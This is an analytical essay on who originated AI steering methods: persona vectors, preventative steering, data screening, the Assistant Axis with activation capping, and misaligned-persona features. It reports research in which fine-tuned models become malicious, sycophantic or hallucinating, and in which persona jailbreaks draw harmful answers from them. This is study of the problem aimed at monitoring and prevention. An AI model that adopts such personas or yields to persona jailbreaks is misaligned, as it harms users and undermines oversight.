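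The dates suggest that Panickssery had the idea before she worked for Anthropic. The December 2023 paper on Contrastive Activation Addition lists her at MATS and cites her post, online by October, on using activation engineering to provoke unwanted behaviour in models. The SPAR project came before the winter MATS cohort. Some of her later advice may date from her time at Anthropic, but the lab most likely gets credit, through the affiliation beside her name, for an idea she had as a fellow.

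The paper lists no affiliation for Nanda, although he worked at Google DeepMind while he was the project's primary supervisor. MATS mentors often supervise fellows outside their regular jobs, and Nanda may have left his affiliation blank to show that he did so here. His employment still matters to anyone asking whether frontier-lab expertise contributed. The printed list names Anthropic, whose connection was probably slight, and omits Google DeepMind.

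The acknowledgements suggest that the money and computing came from outside the labs. Florian Tramèr, a professor at ETH Zürich, provided computing resources. Funding came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker, and AI Safety Support, which also paid stipends to MATS fellows.

Arditi later joined the Anthropic Fellows Program, where he worked on persona vectors, and Gurnee joined Anthropic itself. Panickssery went from MATS fellow to Anthropic employee to listed MATS mentor. Her name beside a fellow's on a new MATS paper would be evidence that lab staff supervised the work, but she was a fellow herself when she worked on the 2023 paper. She also changed her surname, so software that counts authors by name could treat Rimsky and Panickssery as two people.

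### Comparing versions and dating the work

In all three cases, Anthropic's share of the author list rose over time. The forum post on refusal lists no affiliations, so the table uses the ones its five authors later gave in the paper.

| Technique | Authors at Anthropic, earlier version | Authors at Anthropic, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition | 0 of 6 (August 2023) | 1 of 7 (October 2024) |
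| Contrastive Activation Addition | 2 of 6 (December 2023) | 3 of 6 (2024) |
| Refusal direction | 0 of 5 (forum post, April 2024) | 1 of 7 (October 2024) |

Three papers are too few to establish a general rate, but labs recruit from these programs, which is a reason to expect the pattern. People who did their research outside a lab tend to join one, and fewer move the other way soon after writing a steering paper. A survey that uses the latest versions of papers, or looks up where authors work today, will therefore tend to overstate the labs' share. It could also understate that share if someone developed a method at a lab and then left for a university.

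The first step is to open the earliest version. arXiv keeps every version of a paper with its date, and steering researchers often describe a result in a forum post before the preprint. A reader should then compare the number, order and affiliations of the authors across versions, because a new affiliation may belong to someone who joined late. The reader should also compare the content. MacDiarmid's code appears in both versions of Activation Addition, but the experiments on newer models appear only in the second, so the 2024 affiliations may be accurate for those experiments and wrong for the original method.

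An early version can also be out of date, as Tong's case shows, so the next step is to date the research independently. Code repositories record the date of each change and the account that made it. Forum posts by MATS fellows often name the cohort, which narrows the work to a few months. References to web pages may include the date an author last visited them, and a list of software versions shows the earliest date an experiment could have been run. A personal website or a profile on OpenReview, the peer-review platform for many machine-learning conferences, may then show when each author changed jobs. Authors write these profiles themselves and often give only years, which is too coarse to date a move between a summer fellowship and a December preprint.

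Contribution statements deserve more weight than the order of names because they show what each person did. By convention, the first author did the most work and the last author supervised, but equal contributions and large teams complicate this. The refusal paper's statement distinguishes Panickssery's early suggestion from Arditi's discovery, which the author list can't show. But these statements are the authors' own accounts, and a fellow who hopes for a job has little reason to dispute a mentor's version of who had the idea. Most statements are also too short to record how an idea changed in conversation.

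The remaining evidence is often in the acknowledgements, which list programs, funders, donors of computing power and advisers who did not become authors. The post on refusal shows that who counts as an adviser and who counts as an author can change within weeks. Someone thanked only for advice may have contributed as much as a listed author, so it is worth checking the employers of both.

### Affiliation rules and contributor categories

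Springer Nature asks authors to list the institution where they did most of the work as their primary affiliation, and allows them to add a current address if they have since moved. Elsevier also requires the address where the author did the work to remain the main one, with the new address in a footnote. Under either rule, the 2024 version of Activation Addition would still have listed MacDiarmid as an independent scholar, with Anthropic as his present address, and Contrastive Activation Addition would have kept MATS as Panickssery's affiliation.

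These rules don't govern most steering papers, which appear as preprints and at conferences run by academic societies and foundations. The 2024 version of Contrastive Activation Addition appeared at an Association for Computational Linguistics conference, and Arditi and colleagues presented their paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Researchers largely decide for themselves which affiliation to print on such papers. Listing a new employer is not misconduct, and it may follow the employer's own policy, but readers can't assume that the printed affiliation is the one Springer Nature or Elsevier would ask for.

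The publishers' rules would also be hard to apply to fellowships. Arditi worked on refusal first under SPAR and then under MATS, neither of which employed him, and his supervisor worked for a company he had no formal connection to. "Independent" was a fair description of his employment, but a rule based on where he did most of the work would probably have produced "MATS", and no single affiliation could have recorded the whole arrangement.

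Many journals use CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, instead of free-form statements to record what each author contributed. It has 14 roles: conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing. Authors can have several roles and share them with others, and they may mark each contribution as leading, equal or supporting.

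Conceptualization, which covers the ideas and overall research goals, is the most useful category for questions of origin. Methodology covers designing the method, and investigation covers running the experiments. Supervision explicitly includes mentorship from outside the core team, and resources includes computing power. MacDiarmid's library code would come under software. In the refusal paper, Panickssery would get credit for conceptualization and some early supervision, Arditi for conceptualization, methodology and investigation, and Nanda for supervision.

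CRediT would still leave two gaps. Crediting both Panickssery and Arditi with "conceptualization" would hide the difference between suggesting that a refusal direction might exist and finding that removing it disables refusal. The categories also don't include dates or employers, so they could show that Panickssery had an important idea without showing whether she was a fellow or an Anthropic employee at the time. Readers therefore need a dated career history alongside the contribution statement. For these three papers, we can then say with reasonable confidence that MacDiarmid's original code and Panickssery's work on Contrastive Activation Addition came from outside Anthropic. Her refusal idea probably did too, while Tong's position remains unclear.

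## Separating a new method from an inherited one: persona vectors

On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Researchers at universities and nonprofits had already published the basic method, and two Anthropic fellows led the project that added new uses for it.

### From a description to a vector

The researchers give Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the name of a trait and a short description in ordinary English, as DeepLearning.AI explains in *Toward Steering LLM Personality*. Claude writes pairs of opposing system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. For the trait "evil", one prompt tells the model that it is an evil AI and the other that it is a helpful one. Claude also writes 40 neutral questions, for example about how to treat animals, that could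 bring out the trait.

The model under study then answers each question ten times under each prompt. The researchers record its activations and subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. This difference in means gives a candidate persona vector for each layer, and according to Lambert, the researchers choose the one from the layer with the strongest steering effect.

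Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so most of the questions' effect cancels, as it does in Contrastive Activation Addition. Unlike in that method, the model writes its own examples, and a person only has to describe the trait. This is convenient but gives researchers less control over how the examples differ. If a model also writes shorter sentences when told to be evil, the vector will partly be a direction for short sentences.

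The researchers check a vector by adding it to a model's activations in new conversations. According to Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), the "evil" vector made models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information. These results are good evidence that each vector causes the behaviour, but they don't show what else it changes.

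The team used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and ran further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

### Monitoring, prevention and data screening

Once the researchers have a vector, they can monitor a model by measuring how far its activations extend along it. They took this measurement at the end of the prompt, before the model replied. They used system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, and had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, score the trait in each reply. The further the activation extended along the vector, the more of the trait appeared in the reply. A developer could in principle use this measurement as an early warning, although the test was fairly easy because some prompts openly encouraged the trait.

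A model's character can also change during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Training on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. The team built datasets that produce unwanted traits. Models trained on one dataset of wrong answers to math problems showed evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

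One remedy is to subtract the persona vector whenever the model is used after training. This reduced the traits but also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The team's alternative, preventative steering, adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

The earlier flattery example shows why this can work. Plain replies there had a mean activation of (2, 3), and the steering vector was *v* = (3, −1). Suppose that a dataset teaches useful facts in flattering language, and that fitting it means moving the mean activation to (6, 5). The required shift is

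(6, 5) − (2, 3) = (4, 2) = (3, −1) + (1, 3),

where (3, −1) is the flattery and (1, 3), which is at right angles to it, is everything else. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's parameters until they produce the whole shift. If the researchers supply (3, −1) themselves, the parameters only have to produce (1, 3). When the researchers then remove the vector, the mean activation is (3, 6), which includes the facts but no extra flattery. Real fine-tuning adjusts parameters to predict text, not to reach a chosen activation, so the separation is less clean.

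Anthropic loosely compares preventative steering to a vaccine. The comparison is a little misleading because a vaccine trains the immune system, whereas steering this way leaves the model less to learn.

The team also used persona vectors to screen training data. For each prompt in a dataset, the researchers compare the reply in the dataset with the reply the model would have given before fine-tuning. The projection difference is the average gap between the two along the persona vector:

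projection difference = (mean activation on dataset replies − mean activation on the model's own replies) · *v* / |*v*|,

where |*v*| is the vector's length. In the flattery example, the length is √10, or about 3.16. If the dataset's replies have a mean activation of (4, 1) and the model's own replies have one of (2, 2), the gap is (2, −1) and the projection difference is 7 / 3.16, or about 2.2. Training on this dataset should make the model more flattering. With a dataset mean of (1, 2), the projection difference would be about −0.9, and training should make the model less flattering. The model's own replies matter because flattering data will hardly change a model that already flatters just as much.

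On the team's own datasets, projection difference predicted well which traits would appear after training. The team then tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on samples with a high projection difference showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and those trained on low-scoring samples usually showed less. This held even after a language model filtered out samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the samples the method caught looked harmless, such as requests for romantic or sexual role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector, and replies to vague questions, which promoted hallucination.

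### Side effects

Anthropic reported that preventative steering caused "little-to-no degradation" in capabilities, as measured by MMLU. The fellows then tested it on a harder task in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. The model correctly answered about 6% of questions on the new facts before fine-tuning and 93% afterwards, but learning so many unfamiliar facts also made it more likely to make things up.

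Both kinds of steering brought hallucination back to its original level, but when the fellows subtracted the vector after training, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. With preventative steering, accuracy was 79% and MMLU scores held steady. Chen and Arditi call the side effects of preventative steering minor, but a loss of 14 percentage points would matter to anyone who had trained the model to know those facts.

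The team found that preventative steering did little harm when the training data needed no correction. Replying to a reader of the team's LessWrong summary, also titled *Persona vectors*, a team member gave preliminary figures for training on correct medical advice. The original model scored 72.4 on MMLU. Fine-tuning reduced the score to 68.8 without steering, but only to 72.3 with strong preventative steering toward "evil".

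MMLU doesn't measure safety, so a good score doesn't rule out changes in safety. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure, using the original extraction method on the same two models and a larger version of Qwen, and tested whether the models still refused harmful requests. After training on hallucination data without steering, Llama complied with 61.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen model complied with 72.3%. With the strongest preventative steering, the rates fell to 22.0% and 4.4%. Hallucination fell much less, remaining at 94.6% on Llama and 77.3% on Qwen.

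This side effect was beneficial, probably because the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and steering undid some of the damage. But the sycophancy vector raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9%, and on every model at least two safety tests moved in opposite directions. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller changes may be noise. They also steered at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may explain why the traits persisted. Still, the hallucination vector reduced compliance by too much to ignore, which suggests that a persona vector affects more than the trait it is named for.

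### Where the basic method came from

Anthropic wrote that the team built on "prior research in the field" when extracting the vectors. That research goes back at least to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2020), by Dathathri and colleagues at Uber AI, Caltech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They steered GPT-2 without changing its parameters. A small separate model or a list of words scored how well the text fitted a topic or sentiment, and the method repeatedly adjusted GPT-2's activations to raise that score. This was steering in the sense used here, but it had no fixed vector. The method was slow because it had to recompute the adjustment for each new token.

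*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) came mainly from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Subramani, Suresh and Peters searched for vectors that would make GPT-2 produce chosen sentences, and usually succeeded almost word for word. They also averaged the vectors for positive and negative sentences, and used the difference between the averages to change the sentiment of other sentences. The term "steering vector" and the subtraction of one average from another were therefore in print a year before Activation Addition. But Subramani and colleagues had to find each sentence's vector by a slow search, while Activation Addition computes its vector directly from the activations for two prompts.

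Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard published *Inference-Time Intervention* in June 2023, two months before the Activation Addition preprint. They looked for attention heads, small components within each layer, whose activations best distinguished true from false statements, then shifted those activations in the "true" direction as the model wrote. Their most effective version took that direction from a difference in means. Alpaca, a model derived from Meta's LLaMA, went from 32.5% to 65.1% truthful answers on a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Turner and colleagues describe this work as independent of their own, so two groups outside the frontier labs arrived at similar methods within months.

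Zou, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon and several other institutions published the closest precedent for persona vectors, *Representation Engineering*, in 2023. They told a model to be honest in some prompts and dishonest in others, recorded the activations, and extracted a direction from the differences. They used such directions to steer the model and to monitor it, for example to detect lying. Their work also covered emotions and a tendency to seek power, so persona vectors were not the first use of such directions for something like character.

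By the end of 2023, researchers outside the frontier labs had published work using opposing prompts, difference in means, steering and monitoring. The persona vectors team automated the process so that a developer can test a new trait from a written description, without designing an experiment for it. This is useful, but it changes the underlying method only modestly. In its LessWrong summary, the team similarly describes monitoring and control during use as "in accordance with prior work" and calls only preventative steering and data screening "new".

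### Precedents for the newer uses

The idea behind preventative steering was also older. In November 2023, Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave essentially the same explanation for a similar method in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*. Fine-tuning changes a model in proportion to its errors, so a model that already produces harmful replies has little left to learn from harmful data. They therefore made a model behave harmfully during training, then removed the cause of that behavior.

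Zhou and colleagues did this with "security vectors", which are small sets of extra parameters (LoRA) rather than directions in activation space. They trained the vectors on 100 harmful examples, switched them on while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 other harmful examples, and switched them off afterwards. On average, 55% of the model's replies to harmful requests received the worst possible harmfulness score after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0% with security vectors. MMLU scores stayed the same to within a tenth of a point. When they mixed in a new task about fictional people, the model learned it with at least 99% accuracy.

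Preventative steering replaces the trained parameters with a persona vector, which requires no training and has adjustable strength. This is more convenient, but the central insight had been public for 21 months. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the LessWrong summary mentions the Fudan work. Short summaries often omit related research, so the omission is not evidence that the team was unaware of it.

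The LessWrong summary does credit unnamed "recent work" on changing activations during fine-tuning. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues published in July 2025, fits that description. It removes the unwanted concept from the activations during training, whereas preventative steering adds it. Its co-authors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, so this precedent came partly from inside the labs.

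Later researchers treat preventative steering as a method in its own right. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit Center on Long-Term Risk compared it with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning and two other methods in nine experiments. Each experiment measured how well a method suppressed an unwanted trait while the model learned a wanted one. On average, preventative steering balanced the two better than Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning. The group also introduced its own method, which trains LoRA parameters on the unwanted trait, attaches them during fine-tuning and then discards them. This method is much closer to the Fudan design than to persona vectors. It suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering, although they caution that wide confidence intervals leave the size of the improvement uncertain.

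Data screening also has a partial precedent. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson at Princeton looked for harmless-looking training examples that would weaken a model's refusals. They ranked examples by their similarity to harmful ones, measured by either the model's internal representations or the expected effect on its parameters. Fine-tuning on the highest-ranked examples weakened refusals far more than fine-tuning on random ones. Projection difference applies this general idea to any trait with a persona vector and adds the comparison with the model's own replies. That combination appears to be new, although the main evidence is the team's own claim that it is.

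| Component | Earlier work | What persona vectors added |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing prompts | Representation engineering (Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon and others) | Another model writes the prompts from a description |
| Difference in means | Subramani and colleagues (Allen Institute for AI); inference-time intervention (Harvard) | Little |
| Steering during use | All four early methods | Little |
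| Monitoring | Representation engineering | Tests on new traits |
| Preventative steering | Security vectors (Fudan); Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (partly lab staff) | A persona vector in place of trained parameters |
| Projection difference | Screening of harmless-looking data (Princeton) | A score for any trait, relative to the model's own replies |

### Who did the work and who got the credit

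The paper has five authors. Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi led the research as Anthropic fellows, Jack Lindsey supervised it as an Anthropic employee, and Henry Sleight and Owain Evans collaborated from other organizations. DeepLearning.AI lists their institutions as Anthropic, the University of Texas at Austin, UC Berkeley, Constellation and Truthful AI. Constellation runs the workspace that Anthropic's fellows use in Berkeley, so the paper is less independent of Anthropic than the list makes it look.

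The meaning of "we" shifts in Anthropic's announcement. In "At Anthropic, we try to shape our models' characteristics", it means the company. In the next paragraph, "we" have written a new paper, so it must mean the five authors. A reader would naturally take both to be the same group. Readers learn only from the acknowledgements at the end that participants in "our Anthropic Fellows program" led the research.

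The announcement and the LessWrong summary share much of their wording. But where Anthropic wrote that the loss of capability from steering after training "echoes our previous results on steering", the summary omits "our". The difference is revealing because the earlier results came from Anthropic's own published research on feature steering, not from this group of authors.

News coverage differed in the same way. VentureBeat described "a new study from the Anthropic Fellows Program", and PC Gamer, in *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil*, also credited the program. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* opened with "Anthropic has developed a technique" and didn't mention fellows. DeepLearning.AI credited "Runjin Chen and colleagues" at Anthropic and the other institutions, but didn't mention the fellowship. Someone counting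 inventions from news reports could credit the same paper to Anthropic, to a fellowship program, or to a collaboration between Anthropic, two universities and two AI safety labs.

### The case for calling it Anthropic's

Anthropic can reasonably claim credit for the project as a whole. It ran the fellowship, provided the supervisor and published the results under its own name, and VentureBeat credits it with releasing the code. If the project followed the program's usual terms, Anthropic also paid the fellows' stipends and computing costs, and one of its employees proposed the topic. Universities routinely take credit for research by doctoral students they don't employ, often with less involvement.

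The claim that the technique came from inside a frontier lab is weakest for the extraction method. The team took the main steps from published work by people outside the frontier labs, and used models from Alibaba and Meta. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts, but it was available to any paying customer, and another capable model could presumably have done the same job. The same applies to monitoring and to steering during use.

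Preventative steering supports the claim better. The earlier work at Fudan reduces its novelty, but the version with a persona vector seems to have begun with this team. Lindsey may have contributed a good deal to it, but neither the announcement nor the follow-up post states who proposed adding the vector during training. If Chen or Arditi did, the most original part of the paper came from someone Anthropic funded but did not employ. If Lindsey did, an Anthropic employee had the idea and the fellows developed and tested it.

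The same uncertainty applies to projection difference. The Fudan and Princeton groups were already studying how fine-tuning data can damage a model, a problem for anyone who adapts an open-weight model or offers fine-tuning as a service. A company that trains its own models may be more likely to think of screening data for effects on their character, and working at a frontier lab may have made the problem more pressing, but researchers did not need to work at one to notice it.

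Anthropic fellows, under an Anthropic supervisor, automated an existing way of finding steering vectors and developed two new uses for them, preventative steering and projection difference, so the statement "Anthropic has developed a technique" is too broad. Anyone counting where steering techniques originated should leave the extraction method out of Anthropic's total and count the two new uses as joint work by the fellows and the lab, unless the authors publish a fuller account of who contributed each idea.

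## Testing whether the lab's part was needed: the Assistant Axis and parallel discoveries

Preventative steering could be joint work even if Anthropic's share made no difference. One way to test whether it did is to imagine removing the lab's contributions one at a time (the idea, the supervision, the money and the access to models) and estimate whether the technique would still have appeared and, if so, how much later.

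How long outsiders would have taken to find a technique without the lab matters as much as whether they would have found it. If they would have found it three months later, the lab's part has little bearing on the argument about frontier models, but it would matter more if the delay were five years. For *The Assistant Axis*, the paper from January 2026, there is evidence about both what the method required and who else reached a similar result.

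### How Lu and colleagues found the axis

Lu and colleagues wanted to map whole characters, rather than the single traits that persona vectors represent, and to see where a chatbot's default character, which they call the Assistant, lies among them. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including "gamer", "oracle" and "hive", and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as one about people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 across all roles. It also gave 1,200 responses as itself.

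GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers discarded the responses that did not play the role and averaged the activations separately for full and partial performances. One role could therefore yield two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total.

The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Only 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors, although the activations have thousands of dimensions. Along the direction of greatest variation, evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the extreme of the consultants' end. The roles were in nearly the same order in all three models, with a correlation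 above 0.92 between any two.

This direction might mean something else in another model, so Lu and colleagues defined the axis by a difference in means:

axis = (mean activation on default Assistant responses) − (mean of the role vectors),

where the second term includes only fully played roles. Suppose that activations had two dimensions, that the vectors for "ghost" and "bard" were (1, −1) and (3, 1), and that the default Assistant's mean was (5, 4). The roles have a mean of (2, 0), so the axis is (5, 4) − (2, 0) = (3, 4).

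Steering along the axis changed how readily the models gave up their default identity. When Qwen was playing an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. The models also drifted along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature.

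### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to prevent this drift. Adding a fixed vector all the time would push the model toward the Assistant even when it was behaving normally, and Anthropic noted in its announcement that this could harm the model's abilities. Activation capping instead sets a minimum, *τ*, for how far an activation must extend along the axis. If *v* is the axis scaled to length one, and *v* · *h* is less than *τ*, the new activation is

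*h*′ = *h* + (*τ* − *v* · *h*)*v*.

Otherwise the activation stays as it is. In the example, the axis (3, 4) has length 5, so *v* = (0.6, 0.8). With a minimum of 5, an activation of (1, 3) extends 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 along the axis, so capping adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and produces (2.2, 4.6), which extends 5. An activation of (5, 5) extends 7, so capping doesn't change it.

The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama, applying it at an eighth of Qwen's layers and a fifth of Llama's. They used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, in this case by giving it a new persona. Without any intervention, the jailbreaks produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a jailbreak.

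Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, according to the paper, or by "roughly 50%", according to Anthropic's announcement. Both figures are relative, so a model that complied with 80% of the jailbreaks would still comply with at least 32% of them after capping. The models' scores held up on four benchmarks for instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some capping settings raised scores slightly.

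These results probably look slightly better than they should, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on the same tests. Capping also changes more than Anthropic suggests when it writes that "we can leave most behavior untouched". The chosen minimum was close to the average for default Assistant responses, so capping would alter about half of them if they were spread evenly around that average. Still, capping is a real addition to earlier steering methods, because it produced such a large reduction without a measurable loss of ability.

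### Removing one input at a time

Anthropic contributed three of the five authors, Lu's fellowship and early mentorship from Cem Anil. According to the acknowledgements, John Hughes managed the computing and helped with technical workflow.

Of these inputs, privileged access to Anthropic's models mattered least, and the paper would have been much the same without it. Every steering experiment used an open-weight model, and any paying customer could have used Claude to help write the roles and prompts. Lu and colleagues simulated users with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and the same drift appeared with each.

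Anthropic's money was useful but replaceable. Lu and colleagues wrote that they chose the largest models possible "given our compute constraints", which suggests they had a limited budget rather than free use of a lab's cluster. Their largest experiment combined 2,750 opening exchanges with 440 harmful questions, which produced 1.21 million responses per model. Assuming 300 tokens per response and 1,000 tokens a second on two rented processors, generating the responses with Llama would take about 100 hours and cost $600 at $3 an hour for each processor. Grading the responses and repeating the capping tests would raise the cost, perhaps several times over. The $12,000 that MATS offered each fellow for compute in summer 2026 would probably have been enough, although its terms may have been less generous when Lu did the research. Without Anthropic's money, the team would most likely have used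 a smaller Llama model or finished a few months later.

Supervision is harder to replace. Lindsey had supervised the persona vectors project, so he knew the method Lu was extending, including whatever had failed and never reached the paper. But the persona vectors paper had been public since the summer of 2025, and a capable supervisor elsewhere could have worked from it. Without Lindsey, the project would probably have taken longer. It might also have ended with the map of characters, because capping may have been his idea, and the acknowledgements and author list don't show whose it was.

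Looking for the Assistant among a model's characters was a natural next step after persona vectors. The Assistant Axis was the main direction of variation in three models from three companies, so anyone who collected enough role vectors and ran a principal component analysis would very likely have seen it. Capping was a short step from the ablation formula that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. The two formulas are the same when *τ* is zero and the capping formula is applied to every activation.

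Most good ideas look like short steps afterwards, however. It is better evidence if somebody else actually took the step.

### Two teams, one result

The clearest parallel discovery in this field concerns emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow fault makes it malicious in general. In May 2025, Arditi and Chen, the two Anthropic fellows mentored by Lindsey who led the persona vectors project, were looking for the features responsible. They stopped after learning that OpenAI had done similar work, and later published what they had in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025).

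The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two small open-weight models and fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice. They measured each model's mean activation just before it began its reply, subtracted the original model's mean from the fine-tuned model's, and looked for the features most similar to this difference. Claude described the top 200 features, and the researchers used steering to test which of them affected the model's choices on 32 questions, each with one good and one bad answer.

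One Llama feature responded to jailbreaks that ask a model to act evil, and steering with it made Llama call for a nuclear meltdown. Other features corresponded to psychological manipulation and, in Qwen, to sarcasm and fictional villains. Removing ten such features from one layer of each model made misaligned answers much rarer but did not eliminate them, and the models stayed coherent. Arditi and Chen were puzzled that many of the features grew stronger after training on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. When a reader asked whether the result depended on one training run, Arditi and Chen repeated it with three random starts. For Llama, 145 of the top 200 features were the same every time, including all ten they had picked out.

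In June 2025, a team at OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues), which studied GPT-4o, a model whose activations outsiders cannot read. The team measured how much the activation of each of 2.1 million features rose after fine-tuning on wrong advice, took the 1,000 that rose most, and used steering to narrow these to ten. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which activated on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The team also found that the feature could serve as a warning, because it became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their behavioural test detected any misalignment.

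| | Anthropic fellows | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o |
| Features in each autoencoder | 131,072 | 2.1 million |
| Autoencoder's training data | Web text, chats and a little misaligned data | Pre-training data only |
| Fine-tuning data | Bad medical advice | Wrong advice in eight fields, and insecure code |
| Ranking of features | Similarity to the change in mean activation before the reply | Rise in each feature's average activation over the prompts |
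| Main features found | Evil persona, manipulation, sarcasm, villains | Toxic persona, several kinds of sarcasm |

The teams used different models and ranked the features differently, but they found much the same thing, and neither team was indispensable. The fellows would probably have finished their project that summer without OpenAI. They would still have reached the central result, which didn't require a frontier model, but the evidence from GPT-4o would be missing. If the fellows hadn't done their project, OpenAI's paper would have appeared as it did, but other researchers wouldn't have had the autoencoders that the fellows released.

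The two projects weren't fully independent, though. In their acknowledgements, OpenAI's researchers thanked Lindsey, the fellows' mentor, for feedback, along with Evan Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers. Lindsey may have told the fellows about OpenAI's work. Wang and colleagues also drew on earlier Anthropic research, some of it Lindsey's, into comparing a model's features before and after training. Arditi and Chen wrote their post after OpenAI's paper was out and described it as a partial replication, so the main evidence that they had started separately is their own statement. That statement is believable because they made it to explain why they had given the project up. The overlap shows that a second group with close ties to a frontier lab would have made the same discovery, but it is weak evidence about people without such ties.

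### OpenAI's version of the Assistant

OpenAI also found something close to the Assistant Axis. In a December 2025 OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour used the same autoencoder to look for features that had become *less* active after training on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell furthest was most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Steering toward it brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models, with incoherent answers also below 1%.

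This feature behaves much like the axis. Steering GPT-4o toward it produced clear, practical advice. Steering away from it produced "creative, abstract, and whimsical" answers, which resembled the mystical prose Lu and colleagues got from Llama and Gemma. OpenAI found that many of the features that best restored good behaviour were poor at causing misalignment when steered the other way. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that steering toward the Assistant greatly reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks, while steering away increased them only slightly.

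Dupré la Tour had described an early version of these experiments in an appendix added to the earlier OpenAI paper, so the work began before December. Lu and colleagues cite neither OpenAI publication, which is consistent with their having found the axis independently, although Lindsey, at least, knew of the earlier paper. On this evidence, an Assistant direction would have been discovered little or no later without Anthropic. A version that anyone could compute for an open-weight model would have taken longer, since OpenAI's feature came from a closed model. The OpenAI post has nothing like capping, so the case that someone else would soon have invented capping depends on its resemblance to ablation.

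### Looking for a discovery outside the labs

OpenAI is a frontier lab, so its work can't show what would have happened without any lab. To show that, we need a team that reached the result before a lab published it and that had no lab employee as author, mentor or funder. There are more candidate teams for the misaligned persona features than for the Assistant Axis, because many people began studying emergent misalignment at the same time.

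In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a single direction for misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Adding it to a normal chat model made the model misaligned. Removing it from a misaligned model restored good behaviour, even when the direction came from a different fine-tuning run on different data. Wang and colleagues describe this as concurrent with their own work. But this is a third team with lab ties, since Anna Soligo and Edward Turner (not the Alexander Turner of Activation Addition) were MATS fellows and one of their co-authors was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

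*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) came from the University of Bonn, with no evident lab supervisor. It reproduced the result in four open-weight models. Steering along one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Arditi and Chen had already reported three of the four effective Llama features. This is strong evidence that a university group can do such work. But Vetter and colleagues published in August 2026, more than a year after OpenAI, and knew what they were looking for. They also used the fellows' autoencoders for Llama and Qwen, and Google DeepMind's for Gemma.

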